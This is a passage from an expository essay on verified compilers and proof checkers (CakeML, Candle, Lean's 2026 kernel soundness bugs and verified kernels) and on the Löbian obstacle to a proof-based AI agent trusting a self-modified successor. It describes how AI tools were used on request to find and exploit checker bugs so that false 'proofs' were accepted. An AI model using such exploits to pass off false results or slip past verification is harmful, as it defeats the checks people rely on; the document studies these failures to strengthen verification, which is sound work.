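The 2014 compiler did not bootstrap its last stage, which turned an intermediate code into machine code. The developers verified the machine code for that stage by another method. By 2019 the whole compiler went through the four steps.

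### What the theorem says

By the 2019 theorem, any machine code the compiler produces from an ordinary program either behaves exactly as the source prescribes or does so until it runs out of memory and stops. The theorem about M applies this result to the compiler itself. For any input, M either prints exactly what the mathematical version of the compiler would return or runs out of memory and stops early.

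Both theorems assume that the program starts with its memory set up correctly, that nothing else changes this memory, and that operations such as reading files behave as the developers described.

The exception for memory is necessary because CakeML sets no limit on the size of numbers or lists, but every real machine has limited memory. As with Milawa, the theorem alone does not rule out a compiler whose programs all run out of memory immediately, but Tan and colleagues note that users can check for this by running some programs. When the developers allowed only 10 megabytes for data, 3 of their 16 test programs ran out of memory. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) explains how they later developed a way to prove how much memory a particular program needs, which can rule out such an error for that program.

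The compiler may also return an error instead of machine code, for example when a jump in the program is too long for the processor's instruction format. Such errors are rare, and all 16 test programs compiled for all five types of processor that CakeML then supported.

The theorem covers only one round of self-compilation. In *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, a post to the developers' mailing list, Tan (2017) asked whether one could prove a similar theorem about a compiler that had compiled itself several times, once inside HOL4 and then outside it. Tan thought the existing methods would probably be enough. The 2019 paper still has no theorem about running the binaries that M produces. M prints its machine code inside a text file that other tools must turn into a working program, and the developers had not formalised those tools.

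### What stays trusted

The verified binary still depends on several things:

- HOL4 and its logic, including the software and hardware that HOL4 runs on.
- The formal definitions of the CakeML language and the processor's instructions. If a definition is wrong, the theorem is about a different language or machine.
- A small piece of assembly code that sets up memory before the program starts, and the tools that combine it with the compiled code.
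- The operating system and the processor.

Thompson said that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could carry the same kind of fault as a compiler, and that faults at lower levels are harder to find. CakeML's theorem does not rule out an attack on any of these. Kumar still considered CakeML's trusted base smaller than that of any earlier verified compiler.

Members of the project have since extended the proofs to hardware. Andreas Lööw designed and verified a small processor called Silver, and CakeML can compile programs to run on it. For these programs, the proofs connect a high-level specification to the processor's design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Users still have to trust HOL4 and the process that turns the design into a physical chip.

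### Candle

Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Users type commands in the same dialect of OCaml as in HOL Light, and the CakeML compiler, which is part of Candle, compiles them during the session. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025) prove that every statement the machine code of the whole system exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic.

Candle uses the kernel from the earlier work on self-formalised higher-order logic, so the main new problem was the code outside the kernel. Users can run their own programs in Candle, and none of these programs should be able to create a theorem without going through the kernel. Proof assistants of this kind usually rely on their programming language's type system to prevent this. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) instead describes a proof based on a few explicit requirements,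 which the developers built into Candle.

Candle's guarantee covers an output channel that only the kernel controls. By default, this channel prints to the same place as ordinary output, according to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*. A user's program could therefore print a false statement that looks like a theorem. To separate the two outputs, a user has to change a C function and rebuild the system.

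Abrahamsson's statement that anything Candle accepts as a theorem is true holds only if the axioms have a model. HOL4 cannot prove that such a model exists for full higher-order logic without the extra assumption mentioned earlier. Candle greatly reduces the risk of a bug in the prover, but it does not show that the logic is consistent.

HOL4 checked the proofs about Candle, so Candle has not verified itself in the strict sense. Kumar proposed self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers, as self-compilation is for compilers, and sketched how a prover like Candle could meet it.

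### Did CakeML give up any strength?

CakeML compiles itself without weakening its logic or its programming language. HOL4 keeps all its axioms, and CakeML is a general-purpose language whose programs need not halt. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because the theorem about M describes what one list of bytes does, not whether higher-order logic is consistent.

The diagonal argument against self-interpreters doesn't apply to compilers, because a compiler only translates a program, while an interpreter has to run it and return the result. The function compile therefore always halts, even when the program it translates does not. A compiler for System T could be written in System T, although an interpreter could not.

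The process takes a lot of work and computing time. Kumar put the project at roughly 100,000 lines of definitions, proofs and proof automation, not counting HOL4's standard libraries. In 2019, translating the compiler into CakeML took about 9 hours, and evaluating it inside HOL4 took another 24 to 30 hours. Evaluation is slow because higher-order logic has no basic rule for computing a value, so even adding up a short list takes many small inferences.

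Register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in which registers, was too slow to carry out in full inside HOL4. Tan and colleagues instead had an ordinary program outside the logic propose an allocation, which HOL4 then checked. The final theorem does not depend on the outside program being correct, because HOL4 would detect any invalid allocation.

Abrahamsson and Myreen later added a fast computation function to Candle's kernel and proved it correct. *Fast Evaluation in HOL* (Myreen, 2024) reports that the function made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster in their tests. Adding code to a kernel normally gives users more code to trust, but here the proof covers the new code.

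According to Myreen, the compiled programs run at speeds "in the same ballpark" as programs from several ordinary ML compilers. In the 2019 tests, CakeML produced the fastest code of three compilers on two small programs when all three compilers used integers of unlimited size. Its code was much slower than the best compiler's on programs that calculate with very large numbers.

Other projects can reuse CakeML's correctness theorem. Developers of a new compiler that translates its language into CakeML need to prove only that translation correct, because the theorem covers the rest of the compilation. CakeML's website lists PureCake, a verified compiler for a language similar to Haskell, as one that builds on CakeML. The project's 2026 publications include papers on a verified compiler for Scheme that works through CakeML and another for Dafny, a language designed for writing verified programs.

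## How did Lean get proof checkers proved correct in Lean?

At the start of 2026, Lean had no fully verified checker. Users relied on a C++ kernel, and for more assurance they could export a proof and check it again with an independent program. Then AI tools became good enough at finding bugs to get a false theorem past both checkers. Less than three months later, Lean came with a checker written in Lean and a proof, also in Lean, that the checker is consistent.

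### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of CakeML, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything else follows. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

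The kernel's bug involved inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. For example, a tree could consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is "nested" because its definition uses trees inside another type, the list. The kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type, here a special type for lists of trees, and treating the two types as defined in terms of each other.

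The outer type can have parameters, such as the type of a list's entries. A parameter is a "phantom" if none of the data in the type's values mentions it. Phantom parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expressions supplied for them. An expression there could break the typing rules and lead to a proof of False.

nanoda did check these expressions, but it had an unrelated bug. Some Lean expressions pick one component out of a structure, such as the first item of a pair, and they include the name of the structure's type. The old version of nanoda did not verify this name. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place where the official kernel didn't look, so the same expression got past both programs.

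Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the current version already contained a fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models able to find them had just become available.

The developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after Gopinathan's report. They later added a stricter check that the parameters of a nested type really behave as parameters.

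More bugs turned up around the same time. On July 22, Lean (2026) had released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more mistakes with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, on a wider hunt for kernel bugs. Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

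Ordinary users were unlikely to run into the Collatz bug, because the part of Lean that reads their files rejects the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. An attacker has to write a program that sends definitions to the kernel directly. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions without help from the rest of the system.

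Lean's documentation recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user states the theorem in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the proposed proof in an isolated environment, exports it, and checks the exported proof outside that environment. This protects against Hulin's bug, which requires malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) acknowledged in the notes for the fix for the Collatz bug that comparator did not protect against it. The bad expression is part of the proof itself, so only a second checker without the same fault could catch it.

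### Large kernels or separate checkers?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) blames Lean's design. In set theory and in the HOL systems, users assume a few basic principles and construct everything else from them. For example, take the operation that sends a set X to the set containing 0 and x + 2 for every x in X. We can define the even numbers as the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged. Isabelle/HOL obtains its recursive data types and functions by more elaborate constructions, all outside the kernel, so a mistake in one of them cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean and Rocq build much of this into the kernel. Borrowing Bertrand Russell's comparison, Paulson calls Lean and Rocq's approach "theft" and the other "honest toil".

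Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can check them. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. The HOL systems do not need to store proofs, because their programming language lets only the kernel create theorems. Paulson also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

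De Moura defended separate checking in his postmortem, published two days later. The disproof had to exploit two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. nanoda also caught all the mistakes that Selsam found. These are the kind of case Paulson had not seen, although they came from a deliberate search rather than from false theorems that anyone had relied on. Lean (2026) had already argued in a June presentation that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

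Both arguments are sound and compatible. Paulson's gives reason to expect fewer bugs in a smaller kernel, and de Moura's gives reason to expect a second checker to catch many of the rest. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify the kernel's logic, and a public collection of independent Lean checkers had grown to 36 by December. But neither simplifying the kernel nor running a second checker proves that a checker is correct. For the greatest assurance, Paulson recommends Candle, whose developers proved its kernel correct.

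### Lean4Lean

Mario Carneiro had been working on such a proof for Lean for several years. His checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean and does the same things in the same order as the official C++ kernel. It runs 20% to 50% slower, but it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as well as its own source code. Because the two checkers are so similar, most of the bugs and oddities Carneiro finds in Lean4Lean also exist in the official kernel. The project uncovered one soundness bug this way. Lean4Lean also shared the Collatz bug, which de Moura says Carneiro would have found when trying to verify the part of the checker that contained it.

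Proving the checker correct requires a precise statement of Lean's typing rules and a proof that the program follows them. *Lean4Lean* proves many basic facts about the rules, such as that one can replace a variable with any expression of the right type. But the checker's correctness also depends on unique typing, the property that if an expression has two types, the rules make those types equal. For example, the checker may find that a equals b under one type of b, and that b equals c under another. It then concludes that a equals c, which is justified only if the two types of b are equal.

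Carneiro published a proof of unique typing in 2019 but later found an error in it. Lean's rules for types and its rules for equality depend on each other, so Carneiro sorted derivations into numbered levels to avoid circular reasoning. The error was assuming that inserting an expression from level i into a derivation from level j gives a derivation at the higher of the two levels, when only level i + j is guaranteed. Carneiro still believes that unique typing holds, and the consistency of Lean's logic does not depend on it. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), which translates Lean proofs into another system, relies on unique typing and in September still described proving it as ongoing work.

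Carneiro could not copy MetaCoq's approach, which assumes that all well-typed programs halt, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel had constructed a valid Lean expression whose simplification never ends. Lean4Lean instead stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

In August 2026 the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug had been. In October de Moura expected the whole verification to be complete within a few months. By early December there were rumours that an AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published the result.

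### A checker that justifies every step

Breitner did not want to wait for Lean4Lean. He writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that his first idea was a "verifying" checker instead of a verified one. A verified checker comes with a single proof that covers every possible input, while a verifying checker produces a new proof for each input, showing in a simpler logic that every step it took is correct.

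On July 30 Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to modify nanoda in this way. Each Lean expression e was to stand for a set, written [e]. The modified checker had to prove two kinds of statement in set theory:

- If it simplifies e to e′, then [e] = [e′].
- If it finds that e has type t, then [e] is a member of [t].

After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical. The set-theoretic statements were often large, and the checker had to construct them and pass them around at every step.

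The other problem was a loss of information. Suppose f(x) = x + 1 for every number x, and the checker simplifies f(3) to 3 + 1. In set theory, this step is justified only if 3 belongs to the domain of f. Normally one can infer this from the typing rules, because f(3) has a type only if f and its input fit together. But one cannot infer it from knowing only that the result belongs to some set, so the program had to work out the types again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

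Breitner abandoned the approach without announcing it, but he kept the part of the program that justified nested types by building them from simpler types and proving that they obeyed the expected rules. He turned this part into a separate tool, which he announced on August 17. The tool can construct every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones, including the natural numbers and equality.

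This is close to Paulson's honest toil, and it suggests that Lean's kernel could in principle assume much less. However, the rules for the constructed types are theorems, while the kernel applies the corresponding rules for its built-in types automatically as steps of calculation. Replacing the built-in types would therefore change how Lean's existing proofs work.

### con-leche

Breitner's next checker was con-leche, which became part of Lean's distribution in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

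The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a checker has accepted so far. The model follows one that Carneiro constructed in 2019, which Bresolin and Mamino summarise. It has three main properties:

- A statement stands for the set {•}, with a single member, if it is true in the model, and for the empty set if it is false.
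- If an expression has type t, it stands for a member of the set that t stands for.
- If the rules treat two expressions as equal by calculation, they stand for the same set.

For example, 2 + 2 = 4 stands for {•}, and every proof of it stands for •. False stands for the empty set, which has no member for a proof of False to stand for, so an environment containing such a proof has no model. The theorem implies that con-leche never accepts such an environment.

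An environment grows one entry at a time, and the empty environment has a model. It is therefore enough to prove that an environment with a model still has one after con-leche accepts another entry. If con-leche had the Collatz bug, this step would be false for some entries, and the proof could not be completed.

Lean is both a programming language and a logic, so the theorem can be about con-leche's own source code. Harrison had to verify a hand-made model of HOL Light's code instead.

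Like Milawa's theorem, this one would hold even for a checker that rejected everything. But con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. It takes about 100 seconds with eight processor threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It also accepted the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

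Completing Lean4Lean would still be useful because its code closely follows the official kernel, the C++ program that most people use. A proof about Lean4Lean would therefore also be good evidence about the official kernel, unlike a proof about con-leche.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Harrison considered the same risk small for HOL Light, but it is larger when an AI writes the proof, since AI models had just found and exploited such bugs. However, Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Users can also check the proof with nanoda, which has a different author and is written in a different language from the official kernel.

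### A second version in Rust

Even if con-leche's source code is correct, whether its binary works correctly depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The runtime supports a compiled program while it runs, for example by managing memory and calculating with very large numbers.

The runtime has also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a low-level function that cuts out part of a text. The security company found it in September while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but the company's researchers used the bug to make Lean display a nonsensical, very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof is over 13 million lines long.

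To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron correctly implements con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof, but the same fault is unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler and runtime. Wheeler used a second compiler for a similar reason.

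Lean 4.35.0 includes nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command can run them all on a project, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory rather than risk giving a wrong answer. De Moura says the current way of exporting proofs to other checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The developers also want to verify parts of Lean's compiler, as the CakeML project did for its own.

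### How much does the proof assume?

Gödel's theorem applies to con-leche's guarantee because the guarantee covers consistency, not only whether the program follows Lean's rules. The proof therefore assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean's kernel has checked that, under this assumption, every environment con-leche accepts has a model. Harrison used an extra axiom for the same purpose in the proof about HOL.

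The assumption has to be stronger than the consistency of ZFC. Like Coq, Lean has an infinite series of universes, which are types whose members are types. Carneiro's model represents each universe above the lowest by a set whose size can't be reached from below, either by repeatedly taking the set of all subsets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists call such a size an inaccessible cardinal. Each of these sets satisfies all the axioms of ZFC, so if ZFC could prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, it would prove its own consistency.

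Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so a model for it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. ZFC∞, the set theory that matches Lean as a whole, has a separate axiom for each number n, stating that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. A single axiom stating this for every n at once would be stronger, because it would imply that ZFC∞ is consistent.

Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to model set theory in type theory. With n + 2 universes, a type theory like Lean's can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Lean can therefore prove, for each n, that ZFC is consistent with the statement "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals", but it can't prove that ZFC is consistent with all of these statements together.

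Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC∞ is. Any assumption that lets Lean prove its own consistency must therefore also imply that ZFC∞ is consistent, so con-leche's proof cannot assume much less than it does. Because this assumption is at least as strong as the consistency of Lean's logic, the proof gives someone who doubts that logic no new reason to trust it. The proof does rule out a programming mistake in con-leche that would let a contradiction through.

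Bresolin and Mamino showed in 2026 that Lean and ZFC∞ prove exactly the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers. For example, if someone proves in Lean that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), then ZFC∞ proves it too. A mathematician who believes that the axioms of ZFC∞ are true, and not just consistent, can therefore accept the theorem as true.

Removing axioms from Lean weakens the required assumption less than many expected. They thought Lean would be much weaker than ZF without the axiom of choice, which lets it obtain an object from a proof that the object exists. But *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean with only two universes and the law of excluded middle, and none of its usual axioms, proves that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF therefore cannot prove that even this reduced version of Lean is consistent, unless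 ZF itself is inconsistent.

Carneiro's proof represents a set as a tree with a branch for each member. Most axioms of ZF are easy to verify for these trees, but Replacement is difficult. It states that if a rule assigns exactly one object to each member of a set, then those objects also form a set. Building the tree for this new set requires a function that produces each object. Without choice, a proof that exactly one such object exists does not provide that function.

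Carneiro gets around this with a form of recursion that Lean allows whenever there is a proof that the recursion ends. The recursion can return a set even though that proof contains no instructions for building one. At each stage it computes one set, uses that set to decide which further calls to make, and combines the results. This can build very large sets that one could previously only describe. Carneiro proves that if the method fails at some level of the hierarchy of sets, that level is itself a model of ZF. If it never fails, Replacement holds for all the trees, which together form a model of ZF.

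Claude proposed several of the main constructions and wrote most of the Lean proof, which is about 2,000 lines long. Carneiro expects that each further universe adds another inaccessible cardinal, as it does with the axiom of choice, but has not yet checked this. If he is right, removing choice would not weaken the assumption needed to prove Lean consistent.

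## Can an agent trust its own reasoning, or a successor's?

People who use con-leche can accept the assumption behind its proof because they already believe it, whether or not Lean can prove it. An agent that may act only on what it has proved cannot do this. This becomes a problem when the agent can replace its own software, because it must then judge a successor that will also act on proofs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor built on the same principles, so that one design can repeat indefinitely, like floor tiles. The most obvious design for a proof-based agent does not tile.

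### Installing a faster copy

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) discusses an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Suppose an agent A runs such a system and takes an action only if it has proved, in a theory T that contains Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe, meaning that the file stays intact at every later step. If A finds no proof, it does nothing, which is harmless.

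A now considers installing B, a faster program with the same theory and the same rule.

1. A reads B's source code and proves that B will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
2. A does not know which actions B will take. If it could work them all out in advance, it would not need B.
3. So for every action b that B might take, A has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". This is the reflection principle for the sentence "b is safe".
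4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that principle only if it already proves that b is safe.

For example, suppose T proves that wiping the disk is unsafe. Before installing B, A must prove that B will never find a proof that wiping the disk is safe. If T is inconsistent, such a proof exists, so ruling it out would prove that T is consistent, which T cannot do. Because of this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, A has to reject B even though B would protect the file by exactly the same standard as A.

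The obstacle arises when B will act on proofs that A has never seen. It does not arise if B only gives advice, because B can then hand over each proof it finds, and A can check the proof and take the action itself.

Limiting B to proofs of at most n symbols does not help much either. T can prove that it has no contradiction of that length, but Pudlák's lower bounds imply that, for some theories, A would have to write a proof almost as long as the longest one B could use. This is a problem because B was built to do more than A can.

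Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces. They named it after the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. Kumar (2017) notes in a set of slides that the problem also applies to agents that rely on more powerful peers. In both cases, one can reason about the stronger agent only abstractly, from the rules it follows.

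### Trust that runs out

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus its reflection principles, the sentences "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for each φ. T₂ adds the reflection principles for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can install a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ proves that whatever T₂ proves about safety is true. That successor can install one that uses T₁, which can install one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic.

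Each replacement costs one level. The agent with T₃ can prove that T₂ is consistent, and its successor cannot.

An agent that starts at a higher level can be replaced more times, but the replacements still run out. An agent whose theory combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on can trust every one of them, but it has to give its successor a particular Tₙ, after which only n replacements remain. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories that continue far beyond this point, but every descending path through the levels still ends after finitely many steps.

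A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) suggested starting with an enormous n as an easier way out, since adding reflection axioms allows any finite number of generations. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted that finite approaches help "in a sense". But MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of reasoning cannot handle self-reference, which a large n does not explain. It was not planning to run such agents. The reviewer's suggestion is a good answer for an engineer who needs a thousand safe updates, because ordinary software does not depend on the difference between T₁₀₀₀ and T₀.

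### One theory for every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also presented a construction, due to Fallenstein, in which every generation uses the same theory. They called it parametric polymorphism. It adds a constant K to Peano arithmetic, without fixing its value, and the following axiom for each formula φ:

If K > 0 and this theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1) is true.

The theory lets an agent accept what the theory itself proves, but each time the agent does so, it must lower K by 1. We can show by induction that this is safe. If K is 0, the new axioms hold because their condition K > 0 is false, so every theorem is true for K = 0. If K is 1, the new axioms hold because every theorem is true for K = 0, so every theorem is also true for K = 1. The same step leads from each number to the next, so the theorems are true for every natural number K.

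Under a modified rule, A may take an action only if it proves that the file will stay intact through the next K replacements. B follows the same rule in the same theory. If K > 0 and B takes an action, the theory has proved that the action is safe through K replacements, so by the axiom it is safe through K − 1. Installing B counts as one more replacement, so the file stays intact through all K. If K is 0, A only has to check what happens before B makes any replacement of its own. A can therefore approve B, and B can approve its own successor in the same way.

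This avoids Löb's theorem because the theory does not prove that K > 0. It proves that it is consistent if K > 0, but not that it is consistent unconditionally.

Someone outside the system can conclude that the file survives any number of replacements, because the theorem about B is true for every value of K. The agents themselves can conclude only that it survives K of them. This is enough for a goal like protecting a file, which one can check generation by generation, but it is less suitable for an agent that has to compare outcomes over an unlimited future.

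### Reflection in higher-order logic

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this idea in HOL4. They begin with an easier design for the operating system. The system accepts a new version if there is a proof that the version is safe until its next update and a simple comparison shows that the update mechanism, including the proof checker, has not changed. One then has to establish only once that the checker is correct and that its logic proves only true statements, but no update can improve the update mechanism.

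A more general mechanism would accept any version with a proof that all of it is safe, including its own update mechanism. Verifying this requires a reflection principle that later versions can reuse.

Fallenstein and Kumar derive a single use of reflection from the earlier theorem that whatever HOL proves is true in every model. They build a model inside HOL4 that copies HOL4's existing objects, such as its numbers, and prove that a sentence is true in the model exactly when it holds outside it. Together, these results give the theorem that if HOL proves φ, then φ. Their program, about 1,800 lines long, can produce this theorem even for a false φ, in which case the theorem amounts to the statement that HOL does not prove φ.

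The theorem needs the added assumption that there is an inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's type of individuals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this is more than a model of HOL requires. They chose it because set theorists have long studied it, which gives more confidence that the formal version of set theory is right.

However, the proof of φ may use only HOL's ordinary axioms, not the assumption about the cardinal. Trusting proofs that assume n inaccessible cardinals requires assuming n + 1, so the same descending sequence arises, with cardinals as the levels.

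Their solution, called model polymorphism, uses a variable number of cardinals in the way that the earlier construction used K. Write L(t) for the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals of different sizes, all large enough. Write Safe(t, v) for the claim that version v, and any versions that it leads to, behave safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it receives a HOL proof of this statement:

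For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

From the existence of such a proof, HOL4 can infer:

For every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof requires one additional cardinal. But to show that the first version, v₀, is safe for t + 1 updates, we only need to know that each version it installs is safe for t updates. So L(t + 1) is enough to establish Safe(t + 1, v₀), provided someone has checked what v₀ does before its first update. The result has the same form as the statement that v₀ requires of its successors, so a successor can justify its own update mechanism by the same argument.

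Concluding that the system is safe for any number of updates requires assuming L(t) for every t. If a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much larger kind of inaccessible cardinal, then HOL has a model in which this holds. The agents never have to weaken their logic, but the people who trust them need an assumption well beyond the axioms of HOL.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation exposed difficulties the theory had not suggested, the most important of which came from HOL's type variables. For example, the model uses a type variable μ for its universe of sets. If φ also mentions μ, the program produces the assumption that μ is smaller than itself, which makes the theorem useless.

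An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier system that could support reflective reasoning to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer also noted that the project had not yet verified an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have a proof checker that could run inside HOL. Soares agreed, and said the follow-up work was slow because HOL itself needed further development.

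In programming language research, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* also proposes that programs able to inspect and change themselves should have to attach a proof to every change. Amin argues that progress in verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting, and suggests it as a way to organise self-improving systems. A fixed checker can enforce this rule without meeting the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle returns if a change may replace the checker and the proof must cover everything the new checker will accept.

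### Would a self-verifying theory help?

Willard's theories prove their own consistency, so they might seem to suit A. They have hardly come up in the debate about the Löbian obstacle. One commenter on the online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* notes in passing that a system can assert its own soundness only if it is too weak for Gödel's theorems to apply. Beyond that remark, whether Willard's theories suit A has to be worked out from what A needs.

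Proving consistency is enough for the disk-wiping example. Willard's later version of the self-consistency axiom rules out proving both a Π1 sentence and its negation, and "The file stays intact at every later step" is a Π1 sentence. So once A has proved that wiping the disk is unsafe, it can conclude that B will never prove that wiping it is safe. But A could get the same result by giving B a list of forbidden actions. A needs reflection for the harder cases, which are those it has not judged, and no consistent theory of Willard's kind has reflection for every Π1 sentence.

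Willard's weaker principle, tangibility reflection, is more useful. If there is a proof that the file stays intact forever, the theory can conclude that it stays intact for the first 10^100 steps. This does not satisfy a rule that requires safety forever, but suppose every agent's rule requires safety only up to step 10^100. A claim about a fixed number of steps contains no unbounded "for all numbers", so the principle leaves it unchanged. If B proves that an action is safe up to that step, A can conclude that it is. A can also use the fact that B never acts without a proof, because this is a Π1 sentence and Willard's theories can import such sentences from Peano arithmetic.

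In principle, then, a chain of agents could all use the same Willard-style theory and never lose a level. Nobody seems to have built such a chain, and at least one gap remains. The theory has a separate reflection axiom for each sentence, so A would need an axiom for every action open to B, or a way to cover all those actions at once.

This use also avoids the main objection to Willard's self-proofs, which is that they are not evidence. A needs the axiom because its rule does not let it act without one, not as evidence that T is reliable. Its designers already have a proof, made outside the theory, that the axiom is safe to add.

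However, the agents would give up a lot. They could not prove that a program for multiplying numbers of any size always finishes, and depending on the theory, they might also have to do without lemmas. Parametric polymorphism is better for this purpose because it gives a similar guarantee, limiting the number of replacements instead of the number of steps, and lets the agents keep all of Peano arithmetic. Pakhomov's set theory is less useful than either, because it proves its own consistency but has no known form of reflection that A could use.

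### Trust without certainty

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by not requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A person can be 99% confident in a colleague's judgement without being able to prove that the colleague is always right.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a procedure that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and keeps revising these probabilities as it computes. The procedure comes to trust its later estimates. Roughly, conditional on later giving a sentence a probability of at least 90%, it already gives that sentence a probability of about 90% or more. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the procedure never has to prove that its later estimates are right. The guarantee covers beliefs rather than actions, and it holds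 only in the limit, so it does not establish how far to trust the estimates at any given time.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. To keep its successor's design the same as its own, such an agent must not only share a theory with the successor but also expect its choices to be good by the agent's own standards.

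### Is the obstacle an artefact?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the problem comes from a mistaken definition of trust. No agent can prove from first principles that its reasoning fits the world, so every agent that reasons must simply believe it. The paper compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past. An agent that trusts its own reasoning in this way should also trust proofs in the same logic from any source. The paper concludes that a definition of trust is "clearly a bad definition" if it implies that an agent cannot trust itself.

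A commenter asked what the agent is supposed to do with this belief. If the agent adds "T is sound" to T as an axiom, the result is a stronger theory that proves T's soundness but not its own. If the belief stays outside the theory and the agent's rule for acting does not change, the agent will still refuse to install B. The author accepted the theorem and its proof but denied that they reveal a problem. The commenter replied that trust means being willing to hand over an important task, and that an agent unable to do this is badly designed, whether or not one calls it trust.

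Much later, the commenter partly conceded and regretted having insisted on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. The commenter added that the 2013 paper states only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present an obstacle.

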